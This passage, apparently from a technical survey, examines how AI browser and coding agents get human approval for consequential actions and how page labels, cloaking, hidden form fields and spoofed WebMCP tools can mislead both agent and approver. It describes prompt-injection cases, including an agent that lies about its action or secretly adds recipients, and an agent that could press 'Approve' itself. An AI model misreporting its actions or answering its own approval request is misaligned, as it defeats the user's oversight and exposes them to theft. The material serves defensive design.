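Page text reveals little about who wrote it. On a marketplace, the words "verified seller" might come from the marketplace or from the seller's own description. The text the model receives may also differ from the text on the page. *Site Isolation is Dead*, by Lee, Keum and colleagues, examined two open-source agent browsers and seven browser extensions and found a common design in which a script reads the page from within the process that runs it, then passes the text to a better-protected process that communicates with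 the model. An attacker who takes over the page's process through a browser bug can replace that text before it reaches the model.

Labels come from the accessibility tree, a description of the page that browsers maintain for screen readers. It gives each element's role (such as button or checkbox), label and description. Agent builders like the tree because it is compact. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a form field for a weight in kilograms takes more than 100 lines of page code but only a few lines of the tree.

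Many developers leave the labels out. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) examined collections of app screens used in work on computer-use agents. In the newer collection, which covers Android apps, about 43% of the elements that needed a description had none, as did 73% of input controls. These figures are upper bounds, because a screen reader can sometimes use nearby text instead. For websites, *Contextual Associations Between Webpage Elements for Web Accessibility* (2026) cites a survey that found accessibility failures of some kind on 95.9% of the top million home pages.

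A label can also be present but useless. The same paper describes a link labelled "Wikipedia" under the heading "American Broadcasting Company". Someone looking at the page would take it for a link to the article on ABC, but an approver who receives only the label can't tell which article it opens. Some labels are wrong. *A11yLTLNav* (2026), a paper on detecting accessibility failures, lists a checkbox that the page reports as unchecked when it is checked. On a payment form, that could be the checkbox for agreeing to a monthly charge.

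All of this happens without bad intent. A hostile page can also choose its labels to mislead the agent, so that the agent and the approver have different descriptions of the same button. A builder can include both descriptions in the request when they differ. Agreement between them proves little, because the same page supplies both.

### Addresses and destinations

A page cannot fake the address that the browser reports. The approver still has to recognise the site, and the phishing studies showed how easily people accept a near-copy of a familiar name. Even at a genuine address, content posted by strangers may not be trustworthy.

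A page's address does not determine where a form sends its data, as the contact-form test by Irshad and colleagues showed. The form's destination is stronger evidence than a label because the browser acts on it, but only if trusted code reads it from the pending action. Even then, the approver cannot tell from the destination whether the receiving site will charge a card once or every month. A link can also forward the browser to another site after the click.

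### When the agent and the approver get different pages

An approver who opens the page to check it may not see what the agent saw, sometimes because the browser withholds content from the agent for safety. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design that does this for some frames. If a frame's origin (the scheme, host and port its content came from) is unrelated to the task, Chrome's model does not receive the frame. On a shop's page, for example, the user would see banner advertisements that the model does not. With the full design, an agent's summary could therefore omit something visible on the user's screen because the model never received it. The first version tracked only the origins on which the agent could act, so it may not have withheld every unrelated frame.

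Websites can also send different content to different visitors. Spammers have long used this technique, called cloaking, to show search engines one page and people another. *A Whole New World* (2025) warned that hostile sites could do the same to AI agents. In October 2025 the security company SPLX demonstrated this on its own test sites, which served a different page to AI tools including ChatGPT and Perplexity (*OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack*).

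A site first has to recognise the agent, which seems to be easy. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues had six web agents visit their test sites between January and May 2026. They could use network details, request headers and browser settings to distinguish every agent from human visitors and from the other agents. Trying to disguise an agent often made it easier to detect.

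*Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) cautions that sites that recognize an automated browser don't necessarily treat it differently. It cites an earlier survey which found that only 2.9% of 10,000 popular sites blocked one. The best evidence on how sites treat AI agents comes from Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*. In October 2026 they requested pages from 4,705 popular sites under 15 declared identities and compared the results with what an ordinary Chrome browser received. In the main test, the requests differed only in the declared identity, except that one identity also asked for a different text format. When the requests used the name ChatGPT-User, which ChatGPT gives when it fetches a page for someone, 74% of sites returned the same page, 5% returned an altered page and 21% refused.

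Pages change between visits even when the visitor is the same, so Chen and colleagues fetched each one three times as Chrome to measure how much it varied. Without this step, their comparison would have flagged 7.2% of sites for treating one Chrome visit differently from another.

Most refusals seem to be aimed at impostors. Anthropic's real fetcher, which connects from addresses that Anthropic publishes, received 77% of the pages that the researchers' unverified imitation was refused. Most alterations were mundane too. A bot with an unfamiliar name received altered pages on 2.9% of sites, so the AI names added at most 1.7 percentage points. Chen and colleagues reviewed the candidates by hand and found only four sites that addressed AI systems in text that browsers did not receive. Three served documentation. The fourth, a major news publisher, sent AI visitors a page containing a bank's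 sponsored copy, but sent people and Google's search crawler the page without it.

These results are reassuring about ordinary browsing, but they provide little evidence about the pages where an agent is likely to ask for approval. Chen and colleagues never logged in, and they skipped login and shopping-cart pages. They compared text, so they would have missed a substituted image. A hostile site set up to catch agents is also unlikely to appear in a list of popular sites. Many agents don't declare what they are. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, at least six agents in one index use code and network addresses designed to mimic human visitors.

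An approver can't confirm what the agent saw by opening the same address on their phone, because the site may send the phone something else. The evidence in the request should come from the browser session in which the agent is about to act. Loading the page separately can still reveal differences. Chen and colleagues recommend that AI search tools also fetch pages as an ordinary browser would and flag any text that appears only in the agent's copy.

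### The agent's summary

A summary can explain why the agent wants to take an action, which an approver cannot learn from a screenshot or a form. The explanation may reveal that the agent has misunderstood the task. But the summary depends on the page the agent received. Chen and colleagues had six freely downloadable models summarise pages and answer questions about them, using both the version the browser received and the version the agent received. Another model judged whether the two versions would give a user materially different information.

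When the agent received a refusal instead of the page, material differences were 83 to 100 percentage points more common than between two ordinary browser visits. When the agent's version lacked some of the text, the increase was 61 to 78 points. Missing text is more worrying for an approver, because a summary of a shortened page can read normally.

Sites can also influence summaries openly. Some publish a file called llms.txt with information for AI systems. Chen and colleagues found about 70 sites that used this file to tell models how to describe the site, which pages to prefer or which products to recommend. Including such a directive raised the share of answers that followed it by about 7 percentage points across the six models. The increase was nearly the same when the models were told to treat the retrieved content as untrusted.

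## Describing the action from what will be sent, not from what the page says

Just before a browser submits a form, it has the form's destination and the value of every field. Trusted code can use these to describe the action, without relying on the button's label or the agent's summary. This tells the approver what the browser is about to send, though not always what the receiving site will do with it.

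### Consent integrity

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, uses the term consent integrity for the property that an approval request needs. Weng writes about coding agents, which run typed commands and often describe those commands to the approver themselves. A system has consent integrity if it meets four conditions for every consequential action:

1. Truthful rendering: a trusted program outside the agent derives the description from the action itself, not from what the agent wrote about it.
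2. Faithfulness: the description includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data will go or whether the action destroys something, even if the action is encoded.
3. Trusted path: the approver reads the description and answers it through a channel that the agent cannot draw on, cover or answer.
4. Binding: the approval is good only for the action described, and no other action can run under it.

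A system can meet some of the conditions and fail others. For example, a dialog that displays the exact command is truthful, but it isn't faithful if the command is encoded so that nobody can read it.

The idea comes from digital signatures, where the rule is "what you see is what you sign". Hardware wallets, small devices for authorising cryptocurrency payments, follow it by showing the payment on their own screen, so a compromised computer cannot misstate it. Weng gives two reasons why this is harder with agents. First, the component that normally writes the description is the one under attack. Second, a payment needs only a little decoding before a person can understand it, but an agent's action may reach the trusted program as a bare network request or file write, which the program has to translate into terms a person can understand.

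No program can translate everything. A compiled program, for example, may reveal very little about what it will do. Weng therefore relaxes the second condition. The trusted program shows every security-relevant fact it can reliably extract and marks any action it cannot classify as "uninspectable" or high risk. This is meant to prevent what Weng calls a silent approval bypass, in which a security-relevant action runs although the approver saw neither the relevant fact nor a warning. An approver who reads "uninspectable" may not know what to do, but has not been told that the action is safe.

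### Building the action descriptor

The Verifiable Action Card applies the same principle to browser agents. Before any step that might be irreversible, trusted code builds an action descriptor, a structured record of what the agent is about to do.

The code first needs to know which element the agent will act on. This is easy with an agent that reads page text, because, as *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) explains, its action names the element's identifier. Irshad and colleagues built their card for agents that read the DOM and left screenshot agents to future work. The construction then goes as follows:

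1. Find the form that contains the element.
2. Work out which site the form would send its data to. If there is no form, use the link's target, or failing that the site of the current page.
3. Record the element's label, for reference only.
4. Go through every field that has a value, including fields that the page doesn't display. A field supplies the recipient if its name suggests one, such as "payee", or if its value is an email address. A field with a name like "amount", "total" or "quantity" supplies the amount, and an upload field supplies the file.
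5. Decide whether the action would commit the user to something, such as a payment or a message.

The last step ignores the label and triggers an approval request if there is a form that uses POST (the web's standard method for submitting data), a click on a submit button, or a keyboard shortcut for sending. A page therefore cannot avoid the request by renaming its "Pay" button "Continue".

The code also compares the descriptor with the user's instruction. It rates the action as elevated risk if the instruction doesn't mention an outside recipient or the amount, or if the user never asked the agent to submit anything. All of this takes one reading of the page's structure and no extra call to the model.

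### The "Save draft" card

In the "Save draft" example, the code starts by finding the form around the button. The form's destination is the bank's own site, so a check of the destination alone would find nothing wrong. But the form's hidden fields contain an outside email address, the number 5000 and the word "transfer". The form also uses POST and the button is a submit button, so the code treats the click as a commitment. The finished descriptor looks like this:

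| Entry | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Transfer | Not fully explained; a hidden field contains this word |
| Destination | The bank's own site | The form's destination |
| Recipient | An outside email address | A hidden field |
| Amount | 5000 | A hidden field |
| Label | "Save draft" | The button |
| Source of the values | The page, not the user | Comparison with the instruction |
| Risk | Elevated | Comparison with the instruction |

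The card shows the transfer, recipient and amount in the browser interface, with a warning that the values came from the page. Its default answer is "Deny".

The first entry is the weakest. Irshad and colleagues don't define how their code chooses the verb, and this test page made the choice easy by including the word "transfer". A real bank might use an internal code instead, and the verb on the card might then be no more specific than "submit". The recipient and the amount would still alert someone who had expected to save a draft.

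### How well the card worked

Irshad and colleagues tested the card on 13 attack scenarios and 11 legitimate tasks. They ran each agent in three setups: with no approval step, with a prompt based on the button's label, and with the card. They counted an attack as successful only if their test server received the harmful submission, whatever the agent reported.

| Approval step | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Requests per legitimate task |
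|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% | 0 |
| Label-based prompt | 72% | 77% | 1.00 |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% | 0.94 |

With the label-based prompt, agents reached the harmful step in 74% of attack trials and the attack succeeded in 72%, so the prompt stopped almost none of the harmful actions it was meant to catch. The card didn't noticeably reduce the number of legitimate tasks that agents completed. About a fifth of the legitimate tasks failed even without an approval step, which suggests that the agents caused most of the failures.

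The test used software rules instead of human approvers, with a different rule for each kind of request. For a label-based prompt, the software refused only if the label contained one of five alarming words, such as "delete" or "pay", that did not appear in the user's task. For the card, it refused whenever the card showed elevated risk and approved otherwise.

Irshad and colleagues attribute the whole difference between 72% and 0% to the more faithful description, because the simulated human was the same in both cases. But the rule for the card used only the risk rating, not the recipient or the amount. The experiment therefore shows that the code rated the attacks as risky and the legitimate tasks as safe. The researchers leave to a future study whether a person would notice an unfamiliar recipient on the card.

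The scenarios also favoured the card. The legitimate pages either had no outside recipient or used a recipient and amount from the user's instruction. A working gate would not block such pages, which helps explain why the card blocked no legitimate tasks. In ordinary use, people say "pay the electricity bill" without stating the amount, and the card would rate that payment as elevated risk.

Most trials in the main test, 248 of 293, used just two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b. Qwen3.6-27B contributed seven, too few for the paper to report a completion rate on legitimate tasks. A separate GPT-4.1 run that compared using the card against having no approval step had only 20 trials.

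The paper also gives the number of scenarios as 24 in most places but ten in one. Its range for successful attacks without an approval step is 68% to 100% in the abstract and 80% to 100% elsewhere, and the results for individual models support the wider range. It describes Gemini 2.5 Flash, a proprietary Google model, as open-weight. These problems don't change the 0% result, which was the same for every model, but that result needs independent replication on pages that the card's designers did not write.

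In Weng's own tests, an earlier version of the prototype let no harmful commands through silently, but it was actually letting through common forms of abuse. Weng then turned to commands that other people had collected.

### Why one trust list causes both kinds of error

Weng's prototype analyses typed commands. It undoes layers of encoding, reads any script a command would run, and tracks files that came from the network. It requests approval if it finds something dangerous or cannot classify the command. A command passes without a request only if the analysis finds nothing wrong and the program it uses is on a trust list.

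Weng measured what the prototype missed by testing it on 1,330 commands across 478 programs, drawn from a public catalogue of ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs. The prototype identified a specific danger in 405 commands and marked 792 as uninspectable. The remaining 133, or 10.0%, passed silently. Eight of these involved harmless operations such as creating a folder.

Weng measured the burden on ordinary users by running the prototype on 28,798 examples from a community guide to everyday commands. It marked 87.0% as uninspectable, 83.4% purely because the program was not on the trust list. Only 4.1% passed without a request. Some requests were reasonable because the commands deleted files or used administrator rights, so Weng treats the uninspectable share as the better measure of how tiring the system would be.

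Both figures depend on the trust list, since a longer list means fewer interruptions and more silent passes. Every abusive command that passed silently used a program on the list. If Weng removed that program, the abuse would trigger a request, but so would every ordinary use of the program. If Weng added a program, its harmless uses could pass without a request, along with any abuse that the analysis failed to recognise.

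Better analysis can improve the trade-off somewhat. Weng reduced silent passes from 15.0% to 10.0% by extending the prototype to recognise more attempts to read passwords or write files outside the project. But Weng doubts that a program can avoid the trade-off entirely if it only inspects commands from the outside.

A real user would probably see the word "uninspectable" less often than the 87.0% suggests. The guide covers 6,503 programs and each example counts once, but a developer uses a small number of programs repeatedly, and a sensible trust list would start with those. The prototype's safety is also partly hypothetical, because Weng assumed but did not build a trusted display for the approver and a way to stop the agent from bypassing the analysis.

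The Verifiable Action Card does not use an "uninspectable" rating. If its code recognises neither a recipient nor an amount, and the user asked the agent to submit something, the published algorithm rates the action as low risk. The approver then gets a lighter, single-tap confirmation for a form that the code could not interpret. Under Weng's definition, the card should show that the code could not interpret the form.

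A builder could easily add that rating, but many ordinary forms contain fields the code won't recognise. After enough complaints, the builder would want to exempt familiar sites, and the list of exempt sites would involve the same trade-off as Weng's.

### The page supplies the structure

Irshad and colleagues describe the form as something the attacker doesn't control at the moment of sending. This is true in that the browser will send the values the code has just read, if nothing changes in between. But the page's author created the form and named its fields, and the code relies on those names to decide which value is the recipient and which is the amount.

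This can go wrong on honest sites. A Norwegian bank may name its fields in Norwegian, which the code may not recognize. The published algorithm also keeps only one recipient and one amount, and it treats a quantity as an amount. On an order form with both a total and a quantity, whichever comes later replaces the other. A builder could avoid both problems by keeping every match and showing the approver any filled-in field the code couldn't identify.

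Many web applications also send data with a script instead of a form. *ceLLMate* (2025), a proposed system for restricting browser agents, avoids the problem by checking HTTP requests, the messages that a browser sends to websites. Data sent by a click, a key press or a script has to leave the browser as a request, so a single check can cover all three.

### What the server will make of it

Even a complete view of the request shows only what leaves the browser. In one test by Irshad and colleagues, the user asks the agent to pay $20, and the form sends 2000 to a payee the attacker chose. With a different payee, 2000 could be correct, because some payment systems count in cents. The browser cannot determine which unit the server uses. A rule that checks whether the amount sent appears in the user's instruction would flag both cases.

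Sometimes the request contains almost nothing to describe. The last button in an online checkout may send only an order number, while the price, the delivery address and the payment terms are already on the server. Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* that many consequential steps depend on what has already happened in the browser session. Even an accurate descriptor for such a step could tell the approver very little.

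Someone who knows the site has to explain what its requests mean. In the design of *ceLLMate*, web developers provide an "agent sitemap" that translates their site's requests into actions people can understand. Site developers, company administrators or vetted outside maintainers can then supply the rules for what an agent may do. The outside maintainers would work much like the volunteers who maintain ad-blocking lists.

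### Actions that sites declare

Jiang and colleagues go further and propose that agents replace clicking, wherever possible, with "web verbs", functions that each carry out one meaningful operation on a site, such as searching for flights or adding an item to a cart. Each verb's definition includes what it does, which inputs it needs and what it returns, and can include conditions that must hold before and after it runs. A transfer verb with a recipient and an amount as inputs would provide most of the descriptor for an approval step without guessing from field names.

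Their main concern is reliability. In one example, a user wants hotels ranked by their total distance to a set of museums. An agent that worked by clicking put the museums into a single route and used the length of that route. Every click worked and the result looked plausible, but the length of the route isn't the sum of the hotel's distances to each museum. An agent that uses verbs writes a short program in which each distance and the sum are explicit, so a reviewer could spot such a mistake.

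The team wrote verbs for more than ten sites and reports that over a hundred complex tasks all succeeded. This is encouraging for ordinary tasks, but the team both wrote the verbs and chose the tasks, and it treats security as an open problem.

A similar idea has reached browsers as WebMCP, a proposed standard through which a page offers "tools" to an agent. According to Chrome for Developers (2026), sites can try it in Chrome from version 149 and use it to declare what an element is for, so the agent doesn't have to work it out. The standard is at an early stage and, according to the Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft, *WebMCP*, is not on the formal standards track of W3C, the web's main standards body.

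Turning an existing form into a tool takes little work. The developer adds a name and a description to the form, and the browser turns its fields into a structured list of inputs (Klepper, 2026, *Declarative API*). When an agent calls the tool, the browser fills in the form in view of the user, who then has to click "Submit". The developer can also have the browser submit the form automatically, so the site decides whether the user has to click.

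### Who the approver must then trust

Typed actions don't solve the "Save draft" problem when the site is hostile. A page that puts a false label on a button can give its tool the same false name. The browser can check that the amount is a number, but not that the tool saves a draft. In a comment to W3C's security group, Jones repeated a warning that nothing guarantees a WebMCP tool does what it declares. He wanted a separate layer to compare the results with the intention, so that an agent couldn't start ordering goods with his credit card.

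The benefit is greater when the site is honest and the attacker has only posted a comment or review. The comment may still mislead the agent into choosing the wrong tool, but the site defines the tools. If trusted code puts the tool's name and inputs into the approval request, the approver sees the site's description of the action, not the commenter's.

Even then, code from several companies can run as "the site." Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *WebMCP-Phalanx* that a site's own code shares one origin with the advertising and analytics scripts it loads. Under the draft standard, a compromised advertising script could replace one of the site's tools. W3C minutes (2026) show that protecting tools from other companies' scripts was an open issue in April.

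Lee and colleagues propose that the browser record which script registered each tool and let only that script change it. In their tests, this reduced the success rate of attempts to remove or replace tools from 100% to 0%. The browser still has no way to identify which scripts belong to the site, so an advertising script could register a misleading tool of its own.

Their system also watches tools as they run and marks a tool as untrusted if, for example, it is described as read-only but starts sending data. This warning helps with the next call, but the current call may already have sent the data.

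Honest developers can also describe their tools inaccurately. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examined tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the widely used standard for connecting models to outside services and the basis for WebMCP. Of 2,214 servers, 775 (35%) had at least one tool whose description did not match its code. The paper suggests that some developers don't realise a common toolkit can turn their programming notes into the descriptions agents read. These servers are not web pages, but developers of web tools could easily make the same mistake.

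A tool's name can be accurate and still ambiguous. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025) gives the example of a shopping site with a tool called "finalizeCart", which could mean reviewing the cart or paying for it. If the agent guesses wrong, the site can blame the agent for misreading the name, and the agent's maker can blame the site for choosing it. An approver who sees only "finalizeCart" also has to guess whether they are approving a review or a payment.

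The standard's designers have not settled on terms for an action's consequences either. According to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), they discussed in May whether tools should declare an action reversible, destructive or consequential. Drafting an email is reversible and sending it is not, but they found it harder to classify a calendar invitation sent to other people. One participant suggested a category for actions that other people would notice. The group agreed only to collect use cases, and it did not yet have a formal description of the attacks that the standard should withstand.

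Under Jiang and colleagues' proposal, outside developers could write verbs for sites that don't offer any, often by automating clicks on the existing page. The approver would then depend on a volunteer to describe the verb correctly and update it whenever the site changes. The researchers expect sites to replace popular community-written verbs with official ones, which would have more authority.

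Published guidance conflicts on how far an agent should believe a tool's claim to be harmless. Chrome for Developers (2026) advises agent builders to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or "read-only" hint clearly indicates otherwise. Its advice for websites says this hint helps agents decide when to ask the user for confirmation (Chrome for Developers, 2026). A hostile site could therefore avoid a request by declaring its tool read-only. Model Context Protocol (2026) is stricter and says agents should treat the equivalent hints in MCP as untrusted unless they trust the server, because "an untrusted server can lie".

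A builder who follows the stricter rule can still use declarations from unknown sites by letting them add approval requests but never remove them. If an unknown site declares that a tool makes a purchase, believing it leads at worst to one unnecessary approval request. If the site declares that the tool only reads data, the builder should still check what the browser is about to send. A WebMCP tool can be a script whose network request doesn't exist until the script runs, so the check has to hold that request before it leaves the browser.

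## Showing the request where the page cannot draw

Once trusted code has an accurate description of the pending action, it still has to show that description to the approver. The description helps little if the page can cover the amount or the agent can press "Approve" itself. The designers of digital signatures faced this problem in the 1990s, because people sign electronic documents with software they can't inspect.

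### What you see is what you sign

A digital signature is calculated from a file and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file has not changed since it was signed, but not what the signer saw on the screen. According to Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?*, the company's founder Peter Landrock and its technology chief Torben Pedersen coined the phrase "what you see is what you sign" in 1998. It means that the text on the signer's screen is authentic, and that the signer can sign a document only if nobody has tampered with it.

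A signature can mislead even when nobody alters the file. Kain, Smith and Asokan (2002), in *Digital Signatures and Electronic Documents*, describe an employee who submits an expense form that displays modest sums to the manager and larger ones to the office that pays. Both open the same file, and the signature is valid each time because it covers the file, not its appearance. The display can depend on the date, the reader's computer, or another file that the author can edit after the manager signs. Kain and colleagues produced signed documents with changeable contents in Word, Excel, PDF and HTML email, and several commercial signing products accepted them. Their university had been about to deploy such a system but dropped it.

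Researchers considered allowing signatures only on file formats that cannot change, but they hesitated to certify any existing format as safe and were unsure whether office workers would accept a plainer one. Web pages are a harder case because sites routinely show different things to different visitors. An approval request can avoid much of this difficulty by showing the recipient and the amount as plain text instead of reproducing the page.

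In *Robust WYSIWYS*, Josang and Alfayyadh (2008) argue that signing on an ordinary computer is in principle untrustworthy because it is extremely difficult to tell whether the computer has been compromised. A manipulated computer can attribute a commitment to someone who never made it, or release someone from a commitment they did make. Josang and Alfayyadh's method works directly only on plain text, which is less of a limitation for an approval request than for a contract with tables and diagrams.

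Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues argue in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* that the slogan "what you see is what you sign" is wrong as it stands, because people never see the bits they sign, only one possible representation of them. Some piece of software always determines that representation, so the builder of an approval step has to decide which software does this.

### Who can draw, cover and answer

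Weng requires a trusted path, a protected channel between the approver and trusted software. The channel has to work in both directions, since even a perfect display is no help if someone else can send the answer. The approver sees the request on a trusted display, a screen or screen area that neither the page nor the agent can draw on or cover, and neither of them can answer the request shown there.

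An agent's chat is a poor place to ask for approval, because someone other than the agent's owner may be able to answer. Kodathala and colleagues retell a case from the red-team study *Agents of Chaos*, in which an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset and then double-checked. Both times, the confirmation came from the person who had requested the reset, not from the agent's owner.

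The table compares the usual places for a request. It assumes that the software responsible for each display is itself intact.

| Place | Who can draw on it | Who can cover it | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's chat | The agent, and anyone else who can post there | The agent, by adding text until the request scrolls out of view | Anyone who can post there |
| Web page | The page | The page | The page's scripts, the agent and the user |
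| Browser interface | The browser | Other programs on the computer, but not the page | The user, and any agent that can operate the browser's own buttons |
| System dialog | The operating system | Other programs, unless the system prevents it | The user, and a desktop agent unless the system blocks simulated clicks |
| Phone | The service that sends the request | Other apps on the phone | Whoever can unlock the phone |
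| Hardware device | The device's own software | Nothing on the computer | Whoever holds the device and can unlock it |

The Verifiable Action Card appears in the browser interface. In the implementation by Irshad and colleagues, the browser draws the card in its own process, which the page cannot access, so the page cannot pad the card with harmless text or push the amount out of view. Code also converts every value to plain text before displaying it, so formatting hidden in a recipient's name cannot change how the card looks.

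This protects the card from the page, but not necessarily from the agent. The agent in that design picks from a numbered list of page elements that doesn't include the card, but an agent that can move the pointer around the whole desktop could click "Approve" in the browser interface. The builder of such an agent has to block its clicks and keystrokes while a request is open, or send the request to another device. Some operating systems can help. Windows, for example, displays its administrator prompts by default on a separate "secure desktop" that ordinary programs cannot draw on or click.

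A page can still draw an imitation of the approval dialog in its own area. If the user presses the fake "Approve" button, the click goes to the page, and the real request remains unanswered. The imitation is more dangerous when the user approves by typing a one-time code, because whoever receives the code can pass it on. Kodathala and colleagues point out that such a code also contains nothing about the action it approves, so an attacker can use it to approve a different one.

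Weng considers the trusted path weakest in a text terminal on a shared machine and strongest on a separate device. Even there, it guarantees only that the approver receives a faithful description, not that they understand it.

### A payment dialog that the browser draws

European payment rules require that people see the payee and the amount when they authorise a remote payment. On the web, a merchant's page would normally display these, and the bank has to trust that it displayed them correctly. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), a draft standard, gives the job to the browser. A purchase works like this:

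1. The shopper presses "Pay" on the merchant's site.
2. The shopper's bank sends the merchant a random number for this payment, and identifies the passkey the shopper has registered. A passkey is a signing key that the shopper's device typically unlocks with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN.
3. The merchant passes these to the browser along with the payee, the amount and the card.
4. The browser displays the payment in its own dialog. If the shopper agrees, they unlock the passkey, which signs a record of the details displayed.
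5. The merchant forwards the signed record to the bank, which checks it before authorising the payment.

MDN's *Using Secure Payment Confirmation* lists the currency, the amount and the payee's origin among the details the dialog displays. An ordinary passkey could also sign these details, but the ordinary standard doesn't require the browser to show them. Secure Payment Confirmation requires the browser to show them in a way that the merchant's page cannot bypass, even if someone has planted malicious code there.

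The merchant still supplies the values. In W3C's example, a merchant tells the bank that a purchase costs $100 but tells the browser that it costs $1. The browser displays $1, and the shopper agrees. The bank can catch this because the signed record contains the $1 that the shopper saw. A browser agent's approval card also displays values that a page supplied, but most websites have no bank to check those values against a second record of the transaction.

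The standard also lets a browser leave out some of the logos a merchant supplies, but the browser must not put a logo in the signed record unless it displayed that logo. An approval log should likewise include only what the screen displayed. If the log contains everything the builder meant to display, an investigator may conclude that the approver ignored a warning that did not fit.

Browsers may let a site open the dialog without a fresh click from the shopper, which exposes it to the timing attacks that worked on older permission prompts. The W3C suggests that browsers ignore clicks made immediately after the dialog appears. Browsers can also require a click before they open the dialog again on the same page, and a background tab cannot open it.

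The standard includes a testing mode in which the browser acts as if the shopper had read and accepted the payment. Website developers need this for automated tests, and W3C tells browsers to check that they are running in an automated setting before using it. But an AI agent's browser may also be running in an automated setting, so a builder who relies on this dialog should make sure the agent cannot turn the testing mode on.

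Web Platform DX's *Secure payment confirmation* lists support for the feature in Chrome and Edge from version 139, released in August 2025. Firefox and Safari had not implemented it when Chromium's developers posted *Intent to Ship* in 2026. Jacobs (2026) quotes a February 2026 message in which a Chromium developer reported that a redesigned dialog was reaching desktop users. The standard covers only payments, so a builder who wants the same protection for sending an email or deleting a file has to build their own dialog.

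### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required several people to sign each transaction. The signers prepared transactions on a website run by a company called Safe and signed them with hardware devices.

Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said all the signers saw the correct address on Safe's genuine site. The transaction looked like a routine transfer between two of Bybit's own wallets, but the signers actually approved a change to the program that controlled the wallet. That change let the thieves empty it.

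Sygnia, a security company that investigated for Bybit, found malicious code in files that the signers' browsers had loaded from Safe's storage. The code altered only transactions from particular wallets, including Bybit's, and the attackers removed it about two minutes after the theft. Sygnia found no evidence that the attackers had broken into Bybit's systems. Safe traced the intrusion to a developer's compromised computer.

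Requiring several signatures did not help, because every signer relied on the same website. Each signer also had a hardware device with a screen that the website could not draw on. But the device showed the transaction in a coded form that few people could interpret, so the signers had to rely on the website to know what it meant. People in the industry call this blind signing.

The alternative is clear signing, in which the device displays the transaction in words. ERC-7730, a proposed standard for wallets on the Ethereum network, supports this with files that specify how a wallet should display a given program's transactions. Such a file might label one value as the recipient and another as an amount in a particular currency. The wallet can then produce its own readable version of the transaction, so a compromised website no longer controls the only one.

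Someone still has to write these files and vouch for them, just as someone has to describe what a website's requests mean before an agent's approver can understand them. The descriptions also have to state what the request would do. In the Bybit theft, the attackers had named their malicious function "transfer", so a device that displayed only the function's name would still have misled the signers, who needed to know that the transaction would let an unfamiliar program rewrite their wallet.

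### Rules for drawing the card

*Approve What, Exactly?* includes a working system called ASU, for "agent step-up". A gateway on a separate machine intercepts the agent's action, uses it to draw an approval card, and serves the card to the user's phone. The agent receives only a reference number. Kodathala and colleagues give six rules for the card, each addressing a way accurate data can mislead a reader.

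| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Show each value's type and put text in quotation marks | Two different actions that produce the same card |
| Mark invisible characters, replace long runs of blanks with a count, and shorten long values with a visible warning | Blank space that pushes the harmful part off the screen |
| Keep field names chosen by the agent in a separate section, each with a fixed prefix | A field whose name imitates one of the card's own labels |
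| List every recipient, account, web address and file path in the title | An extra recipient in a minor field |
| Flag any command that contains a program to be run | A short command with a much larger effect than it appears to have |
| Fold the agent's explanation into a box labelled as untrusted | An approver who takes the agent's account for the gateway's |

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, but the agent has been compromised and adds a blind copy to an outside address. The agent's description of the email can leave out the copy and be accurate in every other respect. ASU's card shows both addresses in its title and the number of recipients in a note below it.

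The rule about distinct cards addresses a failure that Kodathala and colleagues produced with the software kit for the Model Context Protocol, which lets a server ask the user a question in a form. In their test, the user was shown the same question for a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another, and both payments went through after the user accepted. The protocol's documentation already tells developers to handle sensitive matters differently.

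Sample code for Google's Agent Payments Protocol has a milder version of the problem. The sample card shows a name the merchant chose, but the payment uses the merchant's identification number, so two merchants can look the same on the card. The weakness is in the sample, not the signed payment, but developers often copy sample code.

The rule about field names needs extending for browser agents, because the names in a web form are chosen by the page's author and not by the agent, as they are in ASU. If a card printed those names in the same style as its own headings, the page's author could label an outside account "Verified recipient".

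Listing every recipient could also make a title very long, particularly on a phone. ASU shortens long values but adds a warning and a button to expand them. An email to forty colleagues would probably need something different, such as a count followed by any addresses the user has never written to. ASU already checks for first-time recipients, so it has the information to do this.

ASU also never redraws a card that is already on the screen, so an approver who has started reading can't approve something that arrived later by mistake.

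### When the agent lies about the action

To measure how much a trusted card helps, Kodathala and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted instructions. They ran 609 pairs, each with a legitimate task and an injected one. The agent requested the injected action but claimed to be carrying out the user's task. The approver was simulated by software in two versions, one that compared the card with the user's task and one that treated any of the agent's text shown in the request as true.

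| What the approver received | Attacks that succeeded if the approver compared the card with the task | Attacks that succeeded if the approver believed the agent's text |
|---|---|---|
| Card written by the agent | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Payee and amount only | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Trusted card with the agent's explanation | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Trusted card without the explanation | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The trusted card cut the attack success rate from 0.54 to 0.03 for the approver that compared the card with the task. The remaining attacks used actions that the system allowed without asking for approval, such as fetching a web page, so no card could have stopped them. The 95% interval around 0.03 runs from 0.00 to 0.11, which is fairly wide because the 609 pairs reuse only 26 injected tasks.

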